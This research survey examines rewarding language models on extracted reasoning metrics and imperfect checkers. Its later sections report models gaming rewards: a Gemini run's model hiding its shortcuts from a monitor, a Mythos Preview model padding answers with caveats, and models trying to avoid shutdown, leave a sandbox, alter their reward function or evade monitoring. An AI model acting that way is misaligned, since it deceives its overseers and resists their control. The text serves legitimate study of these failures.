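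Berdoz and colleagues also repeated the extraction with six language models and reported a 1.9% variation in η. Their detailed results show larger differences. For the same reasoning by Qwen3, the average η was 0.15 with one extractor and 0.29 with another. The extractors mostly agreed on the ranking, and all six scored DeepSeek's reasoning lowest. But a reward that nearly doubles when developers change the extractor is harder to interpret than one that varies by 1.9%.

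Berdoz and colleagues propose η as a possible extra reward for training, if extraction becomes reliable and fast enough, and they list gaming of the metric as a risk. They measured existing models and did not train one on the score, so their results cannot show whether a higher η would still mean better reasoning in a model trained to raise it.

### Failed steps, and why a correlation may not survive training

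In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found a simpler measure with a stronger link to correct answers. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn a model's reasoning into a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The Failed-Step Fraction is the share of steps marked this way. If 5 of a graph's 20 steps lie on abandoned branches, the fraction is 0.25. A failed step in this sense need not be false, and reasoning that ends in a wrong answer may contain no failed steps.

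The study covered ten reasoning models, with 16 responses to each question. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of differences in question difficulty. Responses with a lower fraction were more often correct for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the share spent on reviewing earlier steps tracked correctness as consistently.

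Feng and colleagues then sampled 64 responses to each problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction of failed steps. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing a response at random, even though Claude did not see the correct answers when it marked the failed steps.

They also tested whether failed attempts lower accuracy or are just more common on hard problems. They took 240 incorrect solutions by two models, cut each off after a failed branch, and let the model continue eight times, with the branch either kept or deleted. Deleting the last failed branch raised the success rate from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, but less. Failed attempts apparently continue to mislead a model after it has abandoned them.

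None of this shows that a policy should be rewarded for a low fraction. Choosing among 64 responses does not change the model, and the fraction is informative because the model had no incentive to keep it low. Training would create that incentive. The policy could respond by reasoning soundly, but it could also stop admitting that an attempt had failed and present a wrong path as progress, or stick with its first idea instead of exploring. It could also pad the response with items that the extractor credits but that contribute nothing to the answer. Adding twenty trivial steps to the example above would halve the fraction from 0.25 to 0.125. Feng and colleagues measured all their correlations on finished models and left the effect of training to future work.

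The efficiency score has the same weakness. In a straight chain of eight claims, four of which state the solution, the flow passes equally through all eight, so H = log 8 = 3 (in base 2) and η = 0. Now suppose the last claim places a tent, and the model adds a remark for each of the eight surrounding cells that it cannot hold another tent. These remarks are true and would pass the puzzle check. Each receives an eighth of a unit of flow, so H rises to about 3.5. But log V rises from 3 to 4, so η becomes (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2), or about 0.25. With 56 such consequences instead of eight, η would be about 0.55.

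In the solved puzzles, larger graphs tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.33. A policy trained on η could learn to reverse that relationship by enlarging its graphs in ways that raise the score.

### Rewards for following a known path

Other groups have trained on structural measures of reasoning. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a medical knowledge graph. This is a database of facts that each link two concepts by a relation, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. They generated multiple-choice questions from paths of linked facts, so every question came with a path that a good answer should follow.

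The path reward measures coverage, the share of the path's terms that appear in the model's reasoning. It equals 1.2 times the coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two terms appear, with a maximum of 1.5 and a penalty for repetition. A correct answer adds 0.1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. The formula does not test whether the reasoning relates the terms correctly or uses them in the right order.

Suppose a path has four terms. A wrong answer whose reasoning mentions all four gets a reward of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a correct answer that mentions one of them gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The training run compared only two responses at a time. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the higher reward in a group of two gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however close they are. Training on this pair would therefore push the policy towards the wrong answer as strongly as if the rewards were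 far apart.

The reward nevertheless seems to have helped. Kansal and Jha first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). They then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards and tested each version on 3,675 questions.

| Reward after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
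| Answer only, with the heavier penalty for errors | 79.54% |
| Path and answer, without that penalty | 68.03% |
| Path and answer, with that penalty | 82.20% |
| All rewards, including "thinking quality" | 55.21% |

The path reward scored 11.3 points higher than supervised fine-tuning, but the fairer comparison is with the answer-only reward, where the gain was 2.7 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the table gives only one figure for each version and small changes in the reward can have large effects. Combining the path reward with an ordinary answer reward, for example, gave a result 11 points below either reward alone. Kansal and Jha compare their larger, 14-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning but not with answer-only reinforcement learning.

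The "thinking quality" reward shows how crude an extracted metric can be. Half of it depended on whether the reasoning was longer than 20 characters. Another 30% came from counting words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and the last 20% from numbered lists. Kansal and Jha found that it often led to reward hacking and dropped it. It resembles the reward for reasoning phrases that Lv and colleagues tried, whose gains did not last. The run that used the thinking-quality reward scored 55.21%, below the 64.98% of the model before any medical training, but that run combined four rewards, so this one may not be the only cause.

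A follow-up paper, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026), changed the reward to address these problems. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A response receives the path reward, which is at most 0.8, only if its answer is correct. The reward also penalizes long responses, because policies tend to write more and more text, which makes them more likely to mention the path's terms by accident.

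With these numbers, a correct answer always outscores a wrong one, even without the gate. The gate matters when every response in a group is wrong, because training would otherwise reinforce whichever one mentioned the most terms. With the gate, wrong responses of acceptable length all earn −1, so a group of them has no effect on training. (The paper's text describes the gate, but its printed algorithm omits it.) The policy can still raise the reward of a correct response by mentioning terms it does not use.

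Reinforcement learning with this reward raised average accuracy from 87.3% to 89.5% on questions that required three to five linked facts. Stephen and Jha did not run a version with an answer-only reward, so it is unknown how much of the 2.2-point gain came from the path reward.

### Rewards for the shape of the reasoning

A policy can also write its reasoning as a graph in the first place, which removes the need to extract one from prose. In the system of Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, every step has a number, a label such as "generate" or "reflect", and a list of the earlier steps it depends on. Software can then compute rewards without reading the content:

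- The connectivity reward is 1/n for a graph that falls into n separate pieces, so it favours reasoning without isolated fragments.
- The reachability reward is 1 if a path of links leads from the starting conditions to the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- A further reward is the share of steps from which the answer can be reached, so dead ends lower it.

These rewards are exact and take little compute, but the policy itself declares the links between steps. A step that lists an earlier step as its parent counts as connected even if it doesn't follow from that step, so a Miracle Step that lists a parent would earn full marks for reachability.

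Liu and colleagues therefore limit how structure can affect training according to whether the answer is correct. In a group where half the answers are right, every correct response gets an advantage of at least +0.5, which good structure can raise, and every wrong one gets at most −0.5, which poor structure can lower further.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.67% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.80% for ordinary GRPO. The difference is less than one problem out of 30, although the gains on two other mathematics benchmarks were similar in size. Without the limits that put the answer ahead of structure, the model scored 32.50%, below both ordinary GRPO and the 40.00% it had scored before reinforcement learning. The clearest benefit was that the rewards for compact graphs cut the average length of the reasoning on AIME 2024 by about two thirds, while accuracy rose by about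 three points.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many actions. When an agent is shopping for a lotion, the size and scent requirements depend on choosing the right type of product, but the price limit does not. A language model reads the completed attempt and marks which requirements each action met, broke or repaired. Software then computes a progress score. If the agent switches to body wash, it loses its credit for product type and part of its credit for size and scent, but keeps all its credit for price. The reward for each action is the resulting change in this score.

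This design guards against padding, because meeting the same requirement twice earns nothing, and breaking and then repairing it adds up to zero. In most runs, however, Chen and colleagues cap the change from any one action at 0.3 for stability, and they acknowledge that the cap removes the guarantee. Suppose an agent has met all four requirements and then breaks the product type. With a typical setting, progress falls by 0.57, but the cap limits the penalty to 0.3. Removing the error in one action and confirming the right product in the next earns 0.3 and then 0.25, so the agent gains 0.25 overall from the detour. A policy may never discover this loophole, and the reported results are good, with up to 10 points more success on a benchmark of household tasks than a close competitor with the same training budget.

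### Rewards for reasoning that software can run

The most direct way to tie an answer to its reasoning is to compute the answer from the reasoning. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) has models write a graph of constants and arithmetic operations, which a program executes to produce the answer. The reward depends on whether the graph is well formed, whether it produces the right result, and how many of its values match those in a reference solution.

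Tests of faithfulness check whether a model's answer really comes from its stated reasoning. For these tests, the model also writes its answer separately. It earns 3 points if that answer is correct and another 3 if it equals the graph's result, even when both are wrong. Before any credit for matching the reference, a clearly wrong graph with a remembered correct answer beside it earns 4 points. A wrong graph with a wrong answer that agrees with it also earns 4, and a correct graph with a matching answer earns 11. Recalling the answer therefore brings no advantage over an honest error. However, a model could still benefit from recall by writing a graph that consists only of the remembered answer as a constant, which would execute correctly and agree with the stated answer. The credit for matching intermediate values discourages this, but extra constants carry no penalty, so a model could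 list many numbers to match some by chance.

One benchmark tests directly for recall. Senatorov and colleagues took school mathematics problems and redefined the four arithmetic operations separately for each one, so any memorised answer is wrong. Averaged over four small models, accuracy was 35% with graph training and 8% with ordinary answer-only GRPO. Most of that gap comes from supervised fine-tuning on graphs, which reached 33% by itself. The graph rewards added more on other tasks, raising accuracy from 47% to 59% on generated arithmetic problems and from 48% to 61% on logical proofs.

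The result reversed on competition problems from MATH, where graph training scored 19% and ordinary GRPO scored 61%. Memorisation may explain part of that lead, because a contamination test flagged between 26% and 71% of the MATH problems, depending on the model. The graph format itself also seems to lower accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning reached 40% on MATH with ordinary written reasoning but only 14% with graphs, probably because much of competition mathematics does not reduce to a sequence of arithmetic operations.

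## The view that extracted metrics should diagnose models and not train them

The efficiency score and the Failed-Step Fraction were informative about models that nobody had trained to score well on them. On the third view, every extracted metric is informative only for such models, so none should be part of the reward.

The argument is that training on a metric can make a high score weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose that half of all responses are sound, and that 60% of sound responses and 20% of unsound ones score high on some metric. A high score then raises the chance that a response is sound from 50% to 75%, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Training on the metric reinforces high-scoring responses whatever the reason for their scores. If half the responses are still sound after training, but 95% of sound responses and 90% of unsound ones now score high, a high-scoring response has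 only a 51% chance of being sound. The share of responses that score high has risen from 40% to 92.5% with no improvement in the reasoning.

In this example, the training would achieve nothing, and the metric that developers might have used to detect the failure would no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Berdoz and colleagues advise using their reasoning-graph metric as a diagnostic, reported alongside several others, although they also suggest that it could serve as a training signal. Gehrmann argues more generally that metrics and reward models should share methods, but that Goodhart's law prevents either from replacing the other.

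### Training on word overlap

Developers of translation and summarisation systems began training models directly on evaluation metrics in about 2016. The metrics were BLEU, mostly for translation, and ROUGE, mostly for summaries. Both count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference. Researchers usually trained a model to predict each next word of a human text but judged it by its overlap score. Reinforcement learning removed this mismatch by making the overlap score the reward. Gehrmann traces the practice through translation, image and video captioning, and summarisation.

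A text can score well on word overlap without being well written. If the reference is "The council approved the new budget on Monday", the output "Monday the on budget council new the approved" contains the same eight words and gets a perfect score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. It scores zero on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, but a text can match many pairs and still read badly.

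*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2018) compared three versions of a news summariser. The version trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 score, but human raters found its summaries by far the least readable.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability, rated by people from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 |
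| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 |

The results were less bad in translation. When Google's translation team added reinforcement learning on a word-overlap score in 2016, BLEU rose by about a point on English-to-French translation, but human raters did not score the translations any higher.

Researchers first patched the method by mixing the overlap reward with next-word prediction, as Paulus and colleagues did, or by adding hand-written rewards for other qualities. Later they replaced word overlap with metrics that compare meaning, which Gehrmann reports significantly reduced reward hacking. One of these metrics, BLEURT, appeared in 2020 and was tested in a shared evaluation of translation metrics. By 2021 researchers were testing it as a reward. In summarisation, researchers after 2020 mostly used reward models trained on human comparisons.

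The history therefore supports a weaker claim than the third view makes. ROUGE no longer measured quality reliably in systems trained on it alone, but researchers solved much of the problem by training on a better metric. Combining ROUGE with another objective also produced the most readable summaries of the three.

### High scores for the same explanations

Explanation metrics offer a purer case, because it is possible to raise the score while holding fixed the thing it is supposed to measure. An explanation here is a set of words, highlighted in a text, that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined two scores from a benchmark called ERASER. Both use the classifier's confidence in the label it chose:

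comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the highlighted words removed

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text

Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.3. The idea is that removing the words that mattered should leave the classifier unsure. The confidence on the full text cancels out when the two scores are added, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

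Hsia and colleagues exploited the fact that highlighted fragments, and reviews with those fragments removed, look unlike ordinary reviews. They trained a second network to recognise which of the three kinds of input it had received. The system passed full reviews to the original classifier, so predictions and highlights normally stayed the same. When it detected one of the test inputs, it reported a confidence of 1 for the highlighted words alone and 0 for the remaining text.

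| Method of choosing the highlights | Sum of both scores, original | Sum of both scores, gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |

These figures are for film reviews. Highlights chosen at random, without using the classifier, ended up with twice the best score that any method achieved without gaming. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, the gamed version of LIME reached the maximum score of 1.00.

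A second benchmark, EVAL-X, was meant to catch a related form of cheating, in which the highlights merely encode the answer. For example, a system could highlight a full stop whenever it predicts "positive" and a comma whenever it predicts "negative". EVAL-X gives the highlighted words to a separate evaluator model, trained on randomly masked texts, and checks whether the evaluator can predict the right label from them. The evaluator should not be able to infer the label from a full stop alone.

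Hsia and colleagues got past this check by counting words. After the classifier had chosen a label, their method highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. They counted an explanation as encoded only if the evaluator's accuracy fell more than 10% below the classifier's 92.5%. With ten highlighted words the evaluator reached 83.7%, which was enough to pass, and with a hundred it reached 92.4%. The highlights depended only on the label and a table of word frequencies, so they revealed nothing about how the classifier had reached its decision. Keeping the evaluator secret was not a full defence, since Hsia and colleagues could train approximations of it and choose words by majority vote.

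People designed these tricks, and no model discovered them through training. The results prove that a score can be near-perfect without any improvement, but they don't show how often this would happen with a policy trained using such a score as its reward.

### Training on one measure of faithfulness and testing the others

A more direct test of the third view is to train a model on one metric and see whether other metrics of the same quality improve. If they do, the training has probably changed the quality itself. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called FaithMATE for this test. It uses six measures of faithfulness, the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer.

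| Measure | What researchers do | What faithful reasoning should show |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off before it reaches the answer | The model loses confidence in its original answer |
| Adding a mistake | Insert an error into one step and let the model continue | The same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The same |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | Confidence stays the same |
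| CC-SHAP | Estimate how much each input word contributed to the reasoning and to the answer | The two sets of contributions match |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the knowledge in one step | The answer changes |

The first five measures are contextual, which means they do not change the model's parameters. The unlearning measure is parametric because it does. Its graded version is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, so a chain in which two of eight steps matter scores 0.25.

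Sun and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. A model wrote several chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers used one metric to pick the most and least faithful. The model then learned either to imitate the most faithful chain or from the contrast between the two, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). CC-SHAP took too much computing power to train on, so they used it only as a test.

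Training on one family of metrics usually improved the other. Training on a contextual measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score improved contextual measures in 47 of 55. On the science questions, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training on that score directly. Accuracy also rose on the science questions but barely changed on the logic questions.

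Transfer was weaker among the four contextual measures that disturb the reasoning. Training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance. Two of the measures seemed to conflict, since training a model to react to inserted mistakes worsened its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because paraphrasing rewards a model for staying steady when its reasoning is reworded, while the other three measures reward it for reacting when its reasoning is damaged.

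The conflict is clearest where the scores are highest. Sun and colleagues merged separately trained copies of Llama3.1-8B by adding up their parameter changes. The merger of the early-answering and filler-token copies had these scores on the science questions:

| Measure | Original model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.121 | 0.376 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.097 | 0.226 |
| Filler tokens | 0.155 | 0.380 |
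| Paraphrasing (best at 0) | −0.022 | −0.040 |

From the first three rows alone, a reader would conclude that the model had become two to three times as faithful. The fourth row shows that it could also have become easier to disturb in general, even by changes that preserve meaning. The shift in paraphrasing is small, so this is only a suspicion, but it could only have come from a measure that rewards the opposite behaviour from the other three.

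The experiment counts against the strongest form of the third view, that training on a metric only raises the score. But it involved very little optimisation. Average gains were 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for DPO, and each model learned from a fixed set of chains. Reinforcement learning, which would keep generating and scoring new chains, was too expensive with these metrics. A model trained that way would have far more opportunity to find reasoning that satisfies only one measure. And since there is no gold standard for faithfulness, the six measures could still agree because they share a weakness.

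### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

An accident at Google shows how a metric can fail under reinforcement learning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's approach to safety for its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small earlier training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

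In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures showing that, over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Openly mentioned shortcuts fell from about 89 to 80, while silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Yet a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement of more than half.

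In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the other run, but two small runs cannot establish how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of cheating is a form of extraction, and it works only while the model has no incentive to leave those signs out. In line with the third view, Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use the monitors' alerts to find and repair flawed training environments, so the metric still influences training, but less directly. thezvi thinks such strategies have not yet involved enough optimisation to degrade monitoring much in practice, but lists indirect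 pressure as one possible reason monitoring is getting harder.

### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

So far, the harm from training on a bad metric has been limited to bad responses or a useless metric. Some researchers fear that a model that learns to game trivial scores will also misbehave when more is at stake.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) tested this by using supervised fine-tuning to train four models on over a thousand examples of gaming on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then gamed new tasks as well. The largest, GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scores, such as giving dangerous advice and trying to avoid shutdown.

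A later forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, found that fine-tuning on gaming that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful gaming from 28% to 78% on tasks where gaming caused serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where gaming required evading oversight. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes transfer easier. Some standard models also gamed more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evasion, without any fine-tuning.

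These experiments taught models to imitate gaming, whereas a policy rewarded with a flawed metric has to find the flaw first. It may never do so, as in Zhang's runs with incomplete unit tests. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 environments that had previously allowed some form of reward hacking, then placed it in more demanding simulations. The model tried to leave a simulated sandbox, attack simulated infrastructure, change its own reward function and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests.

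That result makes the fear credible for reward hacking in general, but Anthropic chose the environments because they were exploitable, and the account does not distinguish gaming through text from tampering with software. An earlier incident more closely resembles training on an extracted metric. While training Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic found that the model was adding more and more warnings and caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them well. The company went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the environment. Xataka does not report that Anthropic traced any wider misbehaviour to the caveats, but only three days of training were discarded, so there was little time for any to develop.

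A policy can learn that longer lists get more reward without learning anything general about cheating, so a padded response is not necessarily a step towards sabotage. The fine-tuning examples, by contrast, showed gaming repeatedly across many tasks. Whether a training run is more like the first case or the second probably matters a great deal, but none of these experiments trained a policy on an extracted text metric alone and then looked for wider effects.

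### Choosing a model is also optimisation

Critics of the third view point out that measuring a model does not improve it. A hospital that learns its model invents findings benefits only if somebody changes the model or picks a different one. Hsia and colleagues share this attitude, although they present evidence of gaming. They argue that a benchmark exists to inspire efforts to raise its score, and that lowering the error rate on the image benchmark ImageNet took genuine advances in computer vision. They consider a metric that becomes worthless once people optimise it to have been a poor benchmark from the start, and their remedy is to define a better one.

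The second objection is that developers still optimise for a metric when they use it only for diagnosis. They do so when they measure ten models and release the one with the best score, repair whichever environments set off a monitor, or keep adjusting a training recipe until the metric improves. Gehrmann adds that a few dominant leaderboards can lead a whole research field to overfit to the same scores.

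A simple calculation shows how much is lost by choosing among models with a flawed metric. Suppose ten models differ in true quality, and the metric adds a random error that varies as much as quality does. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 2.18 standard deviations of quality above the mean, of which half, 1.09, is quality and half is luck. A perfect metric would on average pick a model 1.54 above the mean, so the flawed one still secures about 71% of the possible gain. The winner's score exaggerates its lead by a factor of two, but if the error is random, developers can correct this by testing the winner again on fresh problems.

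Choosing among more candidates always helps in this model, but it may not with real metrics. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) generated many summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, quality as judged by people peaked early when the score was ROUGE. It peaked later, and at a much higher level, when the score came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. No parameters changed in either case, so selection alone was enough to reach the point where higher ROUGE scores no longer meant better summaries.

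The two uses of a metric therefore differ in degree, but by a lot. Picking one of ten finished models can only exploit the metric's errors that already favor some of those models over others, while reinforcement learning over millions of responses can make responses that exploit an error common even if they were rare at first.

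## Does harm depend on how often a checker errs, or on which errors a model can trigger?

Training can make a checker's errors more common only if something in the response causes them. If a checker passes one wrong answer in twenty at random, the policy cannot learn to cause the mistake, because no wording makes a pass more likely. But the policy can learn to write a particular word if the checker passes every wrong answer that contains it.

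*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally defines random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or on some property of the response, such as its format, a keyword, or how close a wrong number is to the right one. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, while systematic errors can become more or less frequent as the policy changes what it writes.

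Rad and colleagues assume random errors when they show that a policy improves whenever J is above zero. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every correct answer and also every response that contains the word "python". If 1% of the policy's wrong responses contain the word when training starts, the false-positive rate is 0.01, the false-negative rate is 0 and J is an almost perfect 0.99. But a wrong response with the word always passes, so it gets the same advantage as a correct response in its group. If training raises the share of wrong responses with the word to 90%, J falls to 0.10, even though the checker is the same.

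When Egashira and colleagues ran the experiment, the policy lost almost all of its accuracy. This would not have happened if J determined the outcome. J cannot drop below zero in this example, because the checker never rejects a correct answer, so the policy could at worst have stopped learning.

### Triggers added to an arithmetic checker

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one error at a time to a faultless checker and still measure true accuracy. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. The table gives average accuracy on 500 further problems.

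| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
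| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score only a little, even at a rate of 50%. OLMo's score fell more, by up to 13.5 points, so "only slows learning" again understates the harm in a run of fixed length. The format error did almost no harm, because both models learned to avoid the format.

With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then solve the problem as usual. Once nearly every response passed, the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stopped rising at a mediocre level. Qwen kept the ability to solve the problems, getting at least one of 16 attempts right on 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect checker. With "python", that figure was 4.0%.

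A more extreme test shows that the initial error rate predicts little about lasting damage. Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly every correct answer and J was close to zero. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept inserting repetitive English words, which confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A checker that rejected almost every correct answer therefore did less lasting damage than one that was wrong about a single keyword.

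Reducing a checker's error rate can even increase the harm. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted only those on one side, it made strictly fewer errors, but both models did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided tolerance taught the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically. A two-sided tolerance keeps the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

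### Which triggers spread

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues use each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under a perfect checker, of the responses that contain it. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one correct response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. A negative value means the trigger tends to appear in wrong answers.

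They then made about 60 three-word phrases into triggers, with one training run of OLMo for each. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

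Phrases that accompany correct work spread along with it and lead to a plateau. Those that accompany wrong answers lead to collapse if they are common at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering. Rarer phrases of this kind tend to die out, because training makes correct solutions more common and those solutions seldom contain them.

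Gupta and Joshi summarise this finding as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but do not multiply them, and the product fits these four runs badly. It is about −0.008 for "let me verify", which did the least harm, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which did the most, but it is positive for the two phrases that led to plateaus. The two factors are better treated as separate guides to whether the trigger will spread and what changes it will bring. The untrained model already used all of these phrases in 5% to 15% of its responses, so this is weak evidence about exploits that start out much rarer.

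How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" triggered the false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen headed towards collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses a perfect checker's verdicts, so it does not depend on how often the false reward is given.

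A more likely explanation is the difference in average reward between using the trigger and attempting the problem honestly. If responses with the trigger are almost always wrong, they earn about 0.5 on average when the trigger works half the time. Honest attempts earn more once the policy solves over half of the problems. If the trigger works 80% of the time, the policy must solve more than 80% of the problems for honest attempts to earn more, and if the trigger always works, they never can.

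### Exploits that policies found on their own

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand. With real checkers, the policy has to come across an exploit on its own, and its chance of doing so depends partly on which way the checker errs. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and they do so more often on harder material. In Huang and colleagues' tests, recall (the share of correct answers accepted) averaged 86%, but it was 78% on one of the harder problem collections and below 60% on general science. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

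Judges of agents have the same weakness. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two verifiers on 450 human-labelled attempts at tasks from *Gaia2*, a benchmark set on a simulated phone. A language model on its own had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it passed were failures. A verifier that combined fixed rules with a language model reached 0.99.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a two-stage checker, in which rules examined each response first and a small language model rechecked whatever the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second stage, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to check answers. On responses the rules had rejected, this raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from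 0.49 to 0.62.

The checker was a worse source of reward. For about 450 iterations, the training reward agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts, which stood in for the true reward. Then the training reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's assessment later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Even the policy's best version, from before the collapse, averaged only 55.6%.

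The policy never exploited the off-the-shelf checker, even though that checker had the same weaknesses. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish answers, compared with 29.5% and 10.6% for the fine-tuned checker. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the exploit, but writing a brace is easy, and the same model did so against the fine-tuned checker. Chance may have played a part. A third checker, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of these answers, and the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

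Chance played a clearer role in another case that Gupta and Joshi describe. Researchers trained a policy on mathematics ten times, each with a different random seed, using a judge that returned only pass or fail. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy started to submit empty responses, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. Empty responses made up 88% of the false positives. The judge had the same weaknesses at the start of all ten runs, so no error rate measured beforehand could have predicted which five would collapse.

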